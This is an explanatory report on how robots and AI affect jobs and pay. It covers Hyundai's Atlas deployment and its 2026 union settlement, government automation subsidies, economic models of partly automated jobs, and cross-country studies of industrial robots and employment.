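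Preparations are on schedule so far. In September 2026 Hyundai opened a training centre at the Georgia site, where Atlas practises sorting parts in a replica of a car factory, and it plans to expand the centre to about ten times its size in 2027. Lee reports that the group wants to deploy about 25,000 of the robots across Hyundai and Kia production lines worldwide over the next few years. The group is also planning an American factory that could build 30,000 a year. In November 2026 Atlas was headed for its first real-world test in a semiconductor factory, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). A robot that can sort car parts can probably sort parts in other industries too, so displaced workers who change industry may face the same automation there.

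Hyundai has also staged the plan by place, beginning in Georgia with no date for the Korean factories. 虎嗅网's *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026), a Chinese car trade press article, reports that the Georgia plant opened with about 750 robots and 1,450 employees, or one robot for every two people, compared with about one for every seven in a traditional car factory. Hyundai's Korean workers belong to a union with nearly 40,000 members and a long record of strikes. Starting in Georgia let Hyundai avoid negotiating over the first robots with the workers most able to stop them, though the company has not said that this affected its choice of site.

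### The 2026 strike and the August settlement

In January 2026, Hyundai Motor's Korean union told members that no robot using new technology would enter the factories without an agreement between the union and management. It wanted the right to negotiate jobs, pay and transfers before deployment, a demand that Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, describes as a veto. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, reports that the union added a demand for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" to the annual pay talks. The union also wanted a bonus pool equal to 30 per cent of the previous year's net profit, and retirement at 65 instead of 60.

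The demand most closely tied to automation was for fixed monthly pay. Some of Hyundai's workers earn a good part of their income from hours worked, including overtime, and the union feared that robots would cut those hours long before they cut jobs. If an assembler earns a quarter of her pay from overtime and a robot makes the overtime unnecessary, she loses a quarter of her income even if the company keeps a promise of no layoffs, and she does not appear in any count of displaced workers.

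In June, 92 per cent of those voting authorised a strike. The stoppages began on 13 July, when each shift went home two hours early for three days. By 21 August, when the union held its first full-day strike in ten years, its members had stopped work for 60 hours. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) gives an industry estimate of 55,200 cars and more than 2.3 trillion won in lost sales. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) gives a lower estimate of more than 1 trillion won, or about $720 million.

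Sources disagree about how much the strike was about robots. Hyundai said in July that the union's demands concerned pay and conditions and that Atlas would appear first in the United States, in 2028 (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*). Lee, however, names new technology as one of the key issues that held up a deal. The dispute probably would have happened without Atlas, since pay, bonuses and retirement age are regular subjects of Korean car strikes. The robots made the outcome more important and gave the union a reason to bargain over a technology before anyone had lost a job to it.

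Hyundai's management and union reached a settlement on 25 August. Base pay rose by 100,000 won a month, and each worker received a bonus of four months' base pay plus 12.7 million won, 15 company shares and some smaller benefits. Both sides agreed that physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines such as robots, was essential to the company's competitiveness. Hyundai promised to share its progress on new businesses and technologies openly with the union and to respond to changes in the industry jointly with it. The two sides also agreed that Hyundai would hire 500 technical workers for its Korean production lines. According to *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (홍, 2026), it will hire 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028, during a large redeployment of staff while it rebuilds a plant and a production line.

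The union got information and some hiring, but the reported terms include no veto, no guarantee of employment and no fixed monthly pay. 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, report an analysis that describes the deal as a trade between the speed of the factory's transformation and job security. But the reported terms do not seem to limit that speed. They do not delay Atlas in Georgia or set an earliest date for Korea, and the training centre opened four weeks later.

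The 500 jobs amount to an average of 250 hires a year, but about 1,100 of the union's 40,000 members would retire each year if members were spread evenly over 35-year careers. Unless Hyundai recruits well beyond the agreed number, its Korean workforce will shrink by attrition. The two sides also agreed to raise the retirement age to 65 if the law changes, which would slow the shrinkage and protect the remaining workers' incomes but leave fewer openings for young applicants in the meantime.

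Union members ratified the deal with 61.55 per cent of votes cast, according to *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026). Fewer than half of all members voted for it. Still, the settlement commits management to telling Hyundai's workers about coming changes, a commitment that Amazon's warehouse staff and Foxconn's assemblers never had. Its value will depend on what the union can do with the information when Hyundai sets a date for Korea. Older union agreements on automation went further and bound employers on jobs or pay.

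### Governments that pay companies to automate

Chinese provinces and cities began to subsidise automation in the early 2010s under the slogan "machines replacing humans". Zhejiang, south of Shanghai, was an early leader, and the factory cities of Guangdong followed. Dongguan, a Guangdong city with thousands of export factories, set aside 200 million yuan a year for three years from 2014 to help firms buy equipment. The BBC reported in 2016 that 505 factories there had invested 4.2 billion yuan in robots since September 2014.

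Labour shortage largely explains where these campaigns started. China's working-age population began to shrink in 2012, factory wages were rising fast, and coastal cities that depended on migrants from inland provinces could no longer easily staff their production lines. Within each city, firms chose which tasks to automate and had the usual reason to choose those that were cheapest to automate.

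A subsidy can change that choice when the two costs are close. If a task costs $30 an hour with a worker and $33 with a machine, no firm would automate it. When the city pays 15 per cent of the machine's cost, the firm pays about $28 and replaces the worker, though the work now costs $3 an hour more in total. The subsidy has then paid for so-so automation or worse if workers are available at $30. But if the firm cannot find anyone at that wage, the alternative to the machine may be an unfilled order. The case for Dongguan's subsidy therefore depends on how severe the shortage was at each factory.

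Local officials also treated the number of workers replaced as a measure of success. Dongguan's economic bureau announced how many workers the subsidised projects were meant to replace, and the count of 60,000 at Foxconn's Kunshan factory came from an official too. Officials who got credit for large numbers had little reason to check them closely. National policy later moved towards adding robots in more sectors. The 2023 "Robot Plus" plan aimed to double the number of robots per manufacturing worker between 2020 and 2025, and it listed elderly care, farming and dangerous work alongside factories.

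Japan's government chose sectors for automation mainly by their shortage of workers. Its 2015 New Robot Strategy covered manufacturing, services, care and medicine, construction and disaster response, and farming and food. Care is the clearest example. In 2024 the health ministry estimated that Japan would need 2.72 million care workers by fiscal 2040, about 570,000 more than in 2022. The health and industry ministries have kept a list of priority tasks for care technology since 2012, including lifting people out of bed, helping them use the toilet, bathing them and watching over them at night.

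Apart from the night-time monitoring, these tasks are hard for machines, and uptake has been slow. A 2019 national survey found that only about 10 per cent of care institutions had introduced any care robot. The anthropologist James Wright, who spent months in a Japanese care home for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), found that the robots gave staff extra work because they had to move, clean and supervise them. A government can direct money to the sector that most needs workers, but employers still adopt machines first where the work is easy to automate.

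Workers fared fairly well in Japanese care homes that adopted robots. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used differences in subsidies between prefectures to separate the effect of the robots from other differences between homes. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. The monthly pay of regular nurses fell, which the economists think reflects a lighter workload. This is the best evidence that automating short-staffed work need not displace anyone. The result is also what one would expect, since the homes had vacancies, demand was growing, and the robots did only part of the job.

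Japan has since extended the approach to small firms. Under a scheme that began in 2024, short-staffed businesses can pick labour-saving equipment from an approved catalogue, such as serving robots for restaurants or cleaning robots for hotels, and the state pays up to half the price. The catalogue contains only products that firms can already buy, so it covers the work that is easiest to automate. Few people lose a job when a robot carries plates in a restaurant that could not find a waiter, but the remaining waiters may miss out on pay rises that the shortage would otherwise have brought.

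### The British government as an employer

In March 2025 the UK prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the civil service that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that digital tools or AI could do "better, quicker and to the same high quality and standard". On its face, this is a rule for automating tasks in order of ease. Unlike the cost rule, it compares speed and quality but does not mention price, so a department that followed it literally could spend more on software than it saved in staff time.

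The rule also has no stages. It applies to each task as soon as AI is good enough to do it, so the time between waves depends on how quickly the technology improves. It does not cover what happens to civil servants whose tasks are automated.

The government chose how much to save before it knew which tasks AI could do to the required standard. Ten days after Starmer's speech, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said that the government would cut departments' administrative costs by 15 per cent by the end of the decade and that about 10,000 civil service jobs could go. She expected the savings to come from office functions such as human resources, communications and policy advice, and said she would rather spend the money on front-line services. The government set aside £150 million for exit schemes, under which staff can leave with a payment.

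When a government cuts a job, it loses the income tax on the salary and may pay benefits to the person who held it. A private employer can ignore these costs. The government therefore has a financial reason to care whether the people who leave find work, especially if they are far from retirement.

Early trials have not shown how much work the rule would cover. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. That could allow one post in seventeen to be cut, or it could just leave staff slightly less rushed. In the Department for Business and Trade's own evaluation over the same months, with about 1,000 licences, staff saved time on written work such as summaries but were slower and less accurate on some data analysis in spreadsheets. The department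 found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

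## What happens to the work and pay that remain in a partly automated job

British civil servants who saved time with Copilot could spend it on their other tasks or on extra work, or their departments could employ fewer of them. Any employer who automates part of a job faces the same choice. Whether the remaining workers gain depends largely on how the freed time is used, who else could do the remaining tasks and how much more customers buy.

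### Freed time and the remaining tasks

Exposure scores add up tasks as if each were separate. But in many jobs one badly done task spoils the others, as when a clerk checks an invoice perfectly and then pays the wrong supplier. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory of such work, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. His theory multiplies the quality of the tasks together to get the value of the work. A worker who does ten tasks at 99 per cent of full quality produces 90 per cent of the full value, while one who does them at 90 per cent produces only 35 per cent.

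*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a worker with a fixed number of hours. The quality of each task depends on how long the worker spends on it. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spreads the freed hours over the remaining tasks and does them better.

Before automation, the clerk spends two hours of an eight-hour day on each of four tasks. If the quality reached in two hours counts as 1, the day's output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If software does the typing exactly as well as the clerk did, the clerk has 2 hours 40 minutes for each of the other three tasks. Their quality rises to 4/3 and output to (4/3)³, or about 2.37. If software also matches the invoices to orders equally well, the clerk spends four hours on each of the last two tasks, and output rises to 2 × 2 = 4.

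Output can rise even if the software does worse work than the clerk. Suppose it takes over k of n tasks and works at θ times the clerk's old quality. Output changes by a factor of θ^k × (n/(n−k))^(n−k). With one of the four tasks automated, this is 2.37θ, so output rises if θ is above 0.42. With two tasks automated, θ must be above 0.5.

These gains are so large because the model assumes that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. A dispute that gets four hours is probably not settled twice as well as one that gets two. If quality rose only with the square root of time, automating two tasks would double output instead of quadrupling it, and the software would have to reach 0.71 of the clerk's old quality to be worth using.

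The same multiplication makes firms adopt machines in jumps. Suppose the clerk's original output is worth 100 a day, its value rises in proportion to output, and the software for each task costs 150 a day. The table shows the value left each day after the firm has paid for the software.

| Tasks automated | Software 5% worse than the clerk was | Software 5% better | Software 25% better |
|---|---|---|---|
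| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One | 75 | 99 | 146 |
| Two | 61 | 141 | 325 |
| Three | –107 | 13 | 331 |
| All four | –519 | –478 | –356 |

While the software is slightly worse than the clerk, the firm buys none. Once the software is slightly better, the firm automates two tasks together, because automating one makes automating the other more worthwhile. A firm that tried automating only one task at that point would lose money and might wrongly give up. The firm automates the third task only after the software has improved much more. The clerk would see no change for a while and then lose half of the old job at once.

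Pay can rise because there is more to divide between the clerk and the firm. At the middle level of quality, a firm could raise the clerk's pay from 100 to as much as 141 and still break even. Competition from other firms for clerks pushes pay towards that figure, but a firm that can easily find an equally good clerk can keep most of the gain. The increase can't continue for ever. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages rise as machines take over the first tasks and fall once they have taken too many.

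Half of this clerk's tasks are automated, so a simple exposure score would suggest that about half of the work is gone. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. However, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on their model, warns that firms have more reason to invest in automating jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul truck driving, than jobs with many, such as management consulting, even where the jobs with few tasks have low exposure scores. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one task out of twenty still needs the worker for the other nineteen, but if that task is the only one left, the same $10 million eliminates the whole wage.

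The evidence for the focus effect so far is mostly examples. American regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, and the essay describes radiologists as spending more time on patients and complex cases. This fits the model, but it could also happen because the tools are too narrow to replace anyone.

### Whether the remaining tasks need more expertise

Focus raises the value of what the remaining workers do, but their pay also depends on how many other people could do that work. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation raises or lowers this number depending on which tasks it removes.

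In one model, workers must be able to do every task in their job that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task keeps out people without the necessary training. If software takes over the easier tasks, the job becomes more demanding on average, fewer people qualify and pay rises. If software takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify, employment grows and pay falls.

Autor and Thompson illustrate this with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two jobs that computers changed heavily. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping and kept the problems that needed specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept counting, stocking and weighing. The pay figures are hourly averages, adjusted for inflation.

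| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | –31% |
| Accounting clerks: pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: jobs | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks: pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | –13% |

Average pay across all occupations rose by about a quarter over the same years. Relative to that average, accounting clerks' pay therefore rose by about a tenth and inventory clerks' pay fell by about 30 per cent. Accounting clerks' total pay, calculated as jobs multiplied by hourly pay, was about 5 per cent lower in 2018 than in 1980 and was shared among half a million fewer people.

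Computing prices is easy for a computer but takes training for a person, so an employer who starts with the work that is easiest to automate can remove the tasks that justified a job's pay. The inventory clerks kept their jobs, and employers hired many more of them, but almost anyone could do the work that was left.

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018 for 303 American occupations. The wording had changed, so they used a language model to match tasks by meaning and identify which had disappeared and which were new. File clerks, for example, no longer operated keypunch machines. Two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine, compared with 17 per cent of the new ones.

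They then measured the expertise in each task from the words that describe it. Expert words are rare in ordinary texts and belong to one subject. "Elasticity" counts because it nearly always concerns economics, while "pernicious" does not, because it is rare but turns up in many subjects. To keep the method from treating "mop" as an expert word, they corrected it with a list of 3,000 words that American fourth-graders know. The measure is crude and underrates managers' expertise, because descriptions such as "prepare plans" look inexpert. Even so, occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 36 per cent more in 2018.

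When an occupation's average expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its pay grew about 1.8 per cent more than it otherwise would have, and its employment about 5 per cent less. Separately, a 10 per cent increase in the number of tasks went with about 3 per cent more pay and 14 per cent more employment. Changes in expertise account for only about 4 per cent of the differences in pay growth between occupations that remain after allowing for the number of tasks and the broad type of work.

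Occupations can change for many reasons, so Autor and Thompson also calculated how the expertise each one required would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. This prediction doesn't depend on later changes in the occupations. Pay fell in the occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose by a similar amount in those predicted to gain it.

The matching result for employment is weaker and appears clearly only when they leave out four occupations in which employment collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They admit that these cases contradict their model, which assumes that every job contains some simple work that machines can't do. This is a serious exception for people in these jobs, because removing the easier tasks does little for pay if the remaining tasks disappear too.

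Autor and Thompson also acknowledge another explanation for the shrinking number of accounting clerks. Their model assumes that when a service gets cheaper, customers buy proportionately more of it or a better version of it. But businesses may have needed only a limited amount of bookkeeping, which fewer clerks could finish as they became more productive.

### How much more customers buy

Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise for each 1 per cent fall in price. Suppose automation removes 60 per cent of the labour needed to process an invoice, and a bookkeeping firm cuts its price by 60 per cent as well, to 0.4 times the old price. With an elasticity of ε, sales grow to 0.4^(–ε) times their old level. Each sale needs 0.4 times as much labour, so total labour is 0.4 × 0.4^(–ε), or 0.4^(1–ε), times the original.

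The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a firm whose price falls by only 30 per cent.

| Elasticity of demand | Labour needed if the price falls 60% | Labour needed if the price falls 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.82 |

If the price falls by 60 per cent, in step with the labour needed per unit, a demand elasticity of 1 is enough to keep everyone in work, and an elasticity of 2 creates one and a half new jobs for each existing one. But the price can fall that far only if wages make up the whole cost, the machines are free and competition forces the firm to pass on the entire saving. The calculation also assumes that hourly pay and quality stay the same and that customers respond to a large price cut in the same proportion as to a small one.

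If wages are half the cost and nothing else changes, the price falls by 30 per cent. Jobs are then lost even if the elasticity of demand is 2, and it would have to be about 2.6 to save them. It would have to be higher still if the machines cost money. The 30 cents that Amazon expects robots to save on each item would cut the price of a $20 item by 1.5 per cent, which would raise sales by about 3 per cent if the elasticity were 2. That is far too little to make up for a quarter fewer staff at Shreveport, so any growth in warehouse jobs would have to come from customers who were going to buy more anyway.

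The elasticity that matters for workers as a whole is that of the industry, since one firm's new customers may come from its rivals.

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job." In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans uses the example of lawyers to examine when this would be true. If the remaining work on each case stayed the same, lawyers would need ten times as many cases to keep everyone busy. If fees fell by 90 per cent, a price elasticity of demand of 1 would bring in that many cases, but if fees fell by only half, the elasticity would have to be about 3.3.

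The focus effect offers a less demanding route. Lawyers could handle the same cases and spend the freed hours on strategy, and they would all stay in work if clients paid for the extra care. Some clients probably would, for example in a murder trial or a large merger, but few people would pay the old price for a standard will drafted with more care.

### Gains and losses inside one occupation

Average pay in an occupation can rise without anyone in it getting a raise. Accounting clerks' average pay, for example, would have risen if the clerks who left were mostly the lower-paid ones. Autor and Thompson found signs both that jobs paid the same people more and that the people doing them had changed, but their estimates were too imprecise to separate the two effects.

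In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) focus on how workers differ in particular skills, rather than ranking them by a single level of expertise. In their model, someone can be excellent with records and poor with customers, or the reverse, and automation changes which of those skills a job rewards.

Suppose two clerks each spend half the day on records and half on suppliers, and each earns $30 an hour. The first produces $40 an hour with records and $20 with suppliers, and the second produces the reverse. If software takes over the records, the second clerk produces $40 an hour all day. The first would produce only $20, and so leaves for a job that pays $24. A shop manager who earns $26 an hour can produce $38 an hour with suppliers but only $6 with records. This manager would have earned $22 an hour as a clerk before the software,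 and would now earn $38.

Clerks' average pay has risen from $30 to $39 an hour, but one of the two original clerks earns $6 an hour less, and the largest gain went to someone who wasn't a clerk before. Economists who looked only at the average would conclude that automation had been good for clerks. The example leaves out the cost of the software and any change in prices.

Freund and Mann's estimates for language models follow this pattern. They grouped about 19,000 tasks from O*NET into 38 kinds and estimated how much time each occupation spends on each kind. Only 2 per cent of occupations spend more than half their time on a single kind, so nearly every worker affected has other tasks to turn to. They estimated people's skills from the job histories of Americans whom a government survey has followed since 1979. If someone has worked both as a software engineer, who codes, and as an economist,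 who codes and writes, the two wages give an estimate of that person's skill at coding and at writing. If someone has held only one of those jobs, that choice is also evidence, since people probably avoided work they would have done badly.

One simulation uses the Eloundou exposure scores to determine which tasks language models take over, mainly processing information. Office and administrative workers who were best at that work leave their occupations and take large pay cuts. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating other people stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who move in from other occupations once the work that kept them out is automated. The same simulation for industrial robots produces fewer moves between occupations, so occupational averages may be a worse guide to the effects of AI than they were to those of factory automation.

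These are simulations of what automation would do, based on careers that mostly took place before language models existed. They also assume that people can change occupation. For a 58-year-old records clerk in a small town, the next-best job may not exist locally, and the real loss would then be larger than the estimate.

In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) find that in many of the cases they study, inequality between workers first falls and then rises as the technology improves. An early trial in which an AI tool helps the weakest workers most is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a better version.

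Employers can also redraw jobs, which changes who the remaining work suits. Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI begins to read scans, which could have radiologists consult with physicians and also check the AI, or split the work between a senior clinician and a specialist in monitoring the system. In Gans (2026), *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a job's pay depends on its most expert task, and splitting work between people adds work because each person has to reconstruct what the last one did. This extra work can protect a senior job while a junior job disappears. If an AI tool can draft documents, a law firm may have its senior lawyers supervise the tool and stop employing the juniors who used to draft them.

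### Bargaining over the gains

In all of these models, how much of a gain reaches workers depends on whether employers have to share it. Leduc and Liu (2023) argue that the threat of automation can restrain wages even if the firm never automates. Automation is most attractive to firms when workers are scarce, which is when workers could otherwise demand more. A clerk may therefore become more productive when software does half the job but still hesitate to ask for a raise, because the firm could buy software for the other half.

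The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to policy decisions that weakened workers' bargaining position, with little role for technology. This is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that pay fell most among the groups whose tasks machines took over. The two explanations are partly compatible, though, because automation determines how much there is to share and how easily the employer can do without the worker, while bargaining determines how that is divided.

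Automation can temporarily strengthen workers' position. In April 2026 Meta installed software that recorded employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train its AI systems. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against it, and by June Meta had scaled the programme back. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a model of a firm that needs its workers to teach the AI. A worker whose job will end when the training is complete has less to lose from being dismissed for slacking, so the firm has to pay a larger rent to keep that worker trying. The worker can end up better off than without AI, and the firm may train its systems more slowly as a result.

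The firm can remove this advantage by promising a bonus for completing the training. Workers also gain nothing if the AI can learn the job from manuals or from people at another company.

### Harder cases and longer days

Better pay may come with harder work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation can leave people with the difficult work of monitoring the machine and stepping in when it fails. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) applies her point to automated reviews inside companies and notes that a high success rate on routine cases doesn't measure how much work the exceptions take.

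Suppose a clerk answers 80 routine queries a day at three minutes each and 20 difficult ones at twelve minutes each. Software that answers every routine query takes over 80 per cent of the queries but only half of the clerk's eight hours of work. If the firm then keeps half its clerks, each still works eight hours but answers 40 difficult queries a day instead of 20, with no easy ones in between.

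People may also work longer. Gans cites a study by Wei Jiang and colleagues (2025) that links exposure to AI with longer working days, but Hyundai's union feared that its members would lose overtime. Both outcomes are plausible because a robot on an assembly line does hours of work that the firm would otherwise pay someone for, while an AI assistant makes each hour of a professional's time worth more. A manager or an ambitious employee may respond to that by adding hours.

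Some of the extra time is voluntary. Gans's *But I Like Doing This!* describes a software engineer who uses AI to finish documentation and routine debugging faster, then spends the evening refining a tool for pleasure. In the paper, an employer can set a minimum time for each task but can't stop workers from spending extra unpaid time on tasks they enjoy. An employer who wants them to spend less time on an enjoyable task has a reason to automate it, even if the labour saved would not justify the cost, so partial automation could take away the part of the job they liked best.

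Payroll records miss most of this because they show paid hours, not unpaid evening work. A salaried employee who gets a 5 per cent raise after the software arrives but works 10 per cent longer earns about 4.5 per cent less per hour, yet will appear in the statistics to have gained from automation.

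## Jobs lost and kept when factories bought robots

The models of partly automated jobs do not settle whether workers gain or lose, but industrial robots offer a test. Factories have bought robots for decades, and several countries keep records detailed enough to track the workers who were there when the robots arrived. Economists using such records have found job losses in the United States, no overall change in Germany and job gains in Japan.

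Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare different groups. One robot can add jobs at the factory that buys it and remove more at a competitor's factory. It can also leave a welder no worse off, because he moves to another job in the same plant.

Several of these studies use robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. It defines a robot as an automatic machine that users can reprogram for different jobs, such as welding, painting or packing. This excludes conveyor belts and lifts.

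### Fewer jobs in American areas with more robots

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied the United States from 1990 to 2007. Nobody counts the robots in each town, so they predicted the increase from the industries that employed people there. If carmakers across the country add 100 robots for every 1,000 workers, the predicted increase is 20 robots per 1,000 workers in a town with a fifth of its jobs in car plants, and 2 in a town with a fiftieth. They then checked whether employment and pay grew more slowly where the predicted increase was larger.

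Job losses might come before robots, for example if carmakers automate because foreign competition is already hurting them. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots in European industries to identify where the technology had improved, because American firms' troubles should have little effect on robot use in Europe. They also found that the areas most exposed to robots after 1990 had followed no unusual trend before then. The effect of robots was separate from the effects of Chinese and Mexican imports and of offshoring.

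In its main estimates, *Robots and Jobs* finds that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* puts the national job loss at about 3.3 workers per robot. The two figures agree if six in ten adults have jobs, because 1,000 workers then live among about 1,670 adults, and 0.2 per cent of those is 3.3 people. In an economy with 130 million workers, one more robot per 1,000 would mean 130,000 more robots and about 430,000 fewer jobs, or one job in 300.

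The loss near the robots is larger than the national loss. A 2017 version of the work estimated it at 5.6 workers per robot in the local labour market. The national figure is lower because other areas gain something from being able to buy the cheaper goods. The local figure comes directly from comparing areas, while the national one also relies on a model of how areas trade with each other.

Comparing areas also misses effects that are the same everywhere. If robots make cars cheaper and people everywhere spend the saving on restaurant meals, employment rises in every town and the gap between towns stays the same. The method also assumes that every plant in an industry buys robots at the same rate, so it can assign robots to a town whose factories have none.

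### Service jobs in place of factory jobs in Germany

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same method to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. They found no effect on total employment, even though Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2 more jobs in other sectors.

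Most of the new jobs were in services that businesses buy from one another, such as information technology, cleaning and security. Some of these may be existing jobs that moved to a different employer. If a car plant automates its body shop and hires a contractor to clean the building, the cleaning jobs move from manufacturing to services in the statistics. Dauth and colleagues think automation and outsourcing may have happened together in this way.

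The estimates of jobs lost in manufacturing and gained in services are less certain than the figure for total employment. Districts with similar industries tend to experience similar economic shocks, and when Dauth and colleagues allowed for this, neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The gain in services also came mainly from robots in the car industry, which sells much of its output abroad.

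Social security records track nearly every private-sector employee in Germany, so Dauth and colleagues could work out which groups of workers accounted for the fall in factory employment. The table shows the percentage change in manufacturing employment for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, and how much each group contributed to it. The last two columns split the districts by the share of workers who belonged to a union in 1993.

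| Group | All districts | More unionised | Less unionised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers of 1994, still at the same plant in 2014 | +0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Factory workers of 1994, at another plant in 2014 | –0.25 | –0.26 | –0.29 |
| People who started work after 1994 | –0.25 | –0.13 | –0.42 |
| People from other sectors or regions, or without a job in 1994 | –0.14 | –0.12 | –0.17 |
| Total | –0.47 | –0.26 | –0.75 |

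Young people who never got a factory job account for more than half of the total fall in factory jobs, and people who already worked in manufacturing account for about a sixth. More of these existing workers stayed at their original plant where robots were more common, though those who left had more trouble finding another factory job.

The fall was about a third as large in the more unionised districts as in the less unionised ones, and the increase in workers staying at their plants was twice as large. German works councils, which represent employees inside a company, can negotiate deals to avoid mass layoffs, and dismissal is expensive. Dauth and colleagues suggest that these constraints partly explain why workers stayed. They do not claim that unions caused the difference, because unionised districts may differ in other ways, and the margins of error are wide.

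### More jobs where robots became cheaper in Japan

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots and employment*, studied Japan from 1978 to 2017, using the fact that robot prices fell at different rates for different kinds of work. When welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, carmakers, which do a lot of welding, adopted robots faster than makers of electrical machinery, which do more assembly. Comparing industries in this way shows what happened to employment when robots became cheaper for technical reasons, provided that robot prices did not respond to how well the industries buying them were doing.

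Adachi and colleagues found that cheaper robots led to both more robots and more jobs. When a fall in price raises the number of robots in an industry by 1 per cent, employment there rises by 0.28 per cent, according to a summary of an earlier version of the study by ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank in Washington. Adachi and colleagues attribute the job growth to higher productivity, which let the industries that bought robots produce more.

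Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) had applied the American method to Japanese regions and found no clear link between robots and total employment, and a positive link with manufacturing employment. The Japanese result therefore does not come only from using prices.

### Why the sign changes from country to country

Several differences between the countries could explain the results, and no study separates them fully. The economists point out in a column for RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, that Japan adopted robots very early and made its own. Money that a Japanese carmaker spent on robots therefore paid wages at a Japanese robot maker, whereas American factories import most of their robots.

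ITIF adds that Japan was short of workers after the war. Robots that fill vacancies, as in the Japanese care homes, do not displace anyone.

Exports probably matter too. As the bookkeeping firm example showed, automation keeps everyone in work only if customers respond strongly to lower prices. A country's carmakers can win customers from foreign carmakers, so their sales respond more strongly to lower prices than total world demand for cars does. This would help explain the gains in Japan and the role of car robots in Germany. Some of the jobs gained in one country may therefore be jobs lost in another. The economist Marius Faber extended the American method across the border and found that robots in the United States reduced employment in the Mexican areas most exposed to them.

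Job protection might help explain why Germany lost about half as many factory jobs per robot as the United States, but it would not by itself create the new service jobs that made up for Germany's losses. The American result is therefore a poor forecast for a country with scarce labour and strong exports, as is the Japanese result for a country without them.

### Firms that grow while their rivals shrink

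Studies of individual firms usually find that those that buy robots add jobs. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters were large and employed about a fifth of the manufacturing workforce. They expanded, but their competitors shrank, and employment in their industries fell overall. Using a survey of Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016, Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found that firms that adopted robots raised employment by about 10 per cent within four years, while firms that did not lost a substantial number of jobs.

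Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, found the same pattern in the Netherlands between 2009 and 2020. Adopters' output rose by about 15 per cent and total hours worked by 4.3 per cent, compared with similar firms that had no robots. Firms without robots worked 6 per cent fewer hours where the share of industry sales going to rivals with robots was one standard deviation higher, which is a large but not unusual difference.

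Job gains at firms that adopt robots do not add up to a gain for the industry when other firms lose more jobs. In an industry with 10,000 workers, if adopters employ a fifth of them, as in France, and grow by 4.3 per cent, they add 86 jobs. The other firms employ 8,000 workers, so they cancel that gain if they shrink by 1.1 per cent. If they shrink by 6 per cent, they lose 480 jobs, and the industry ends up with 394 fewer.

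The shrinking rivals can also make the adopters' growth look larger than it was. If firms without robots cut their hours by 6 per cent and adopters cut theirs by 2 per cent, the adopters appear to have grown by about 4.3 per cent "relative to comparable firms", although their hours fell. Acemoglu and colleagues tested for this and their estimate held up, but the problem could affect any study that compares adopters with their own competitors.

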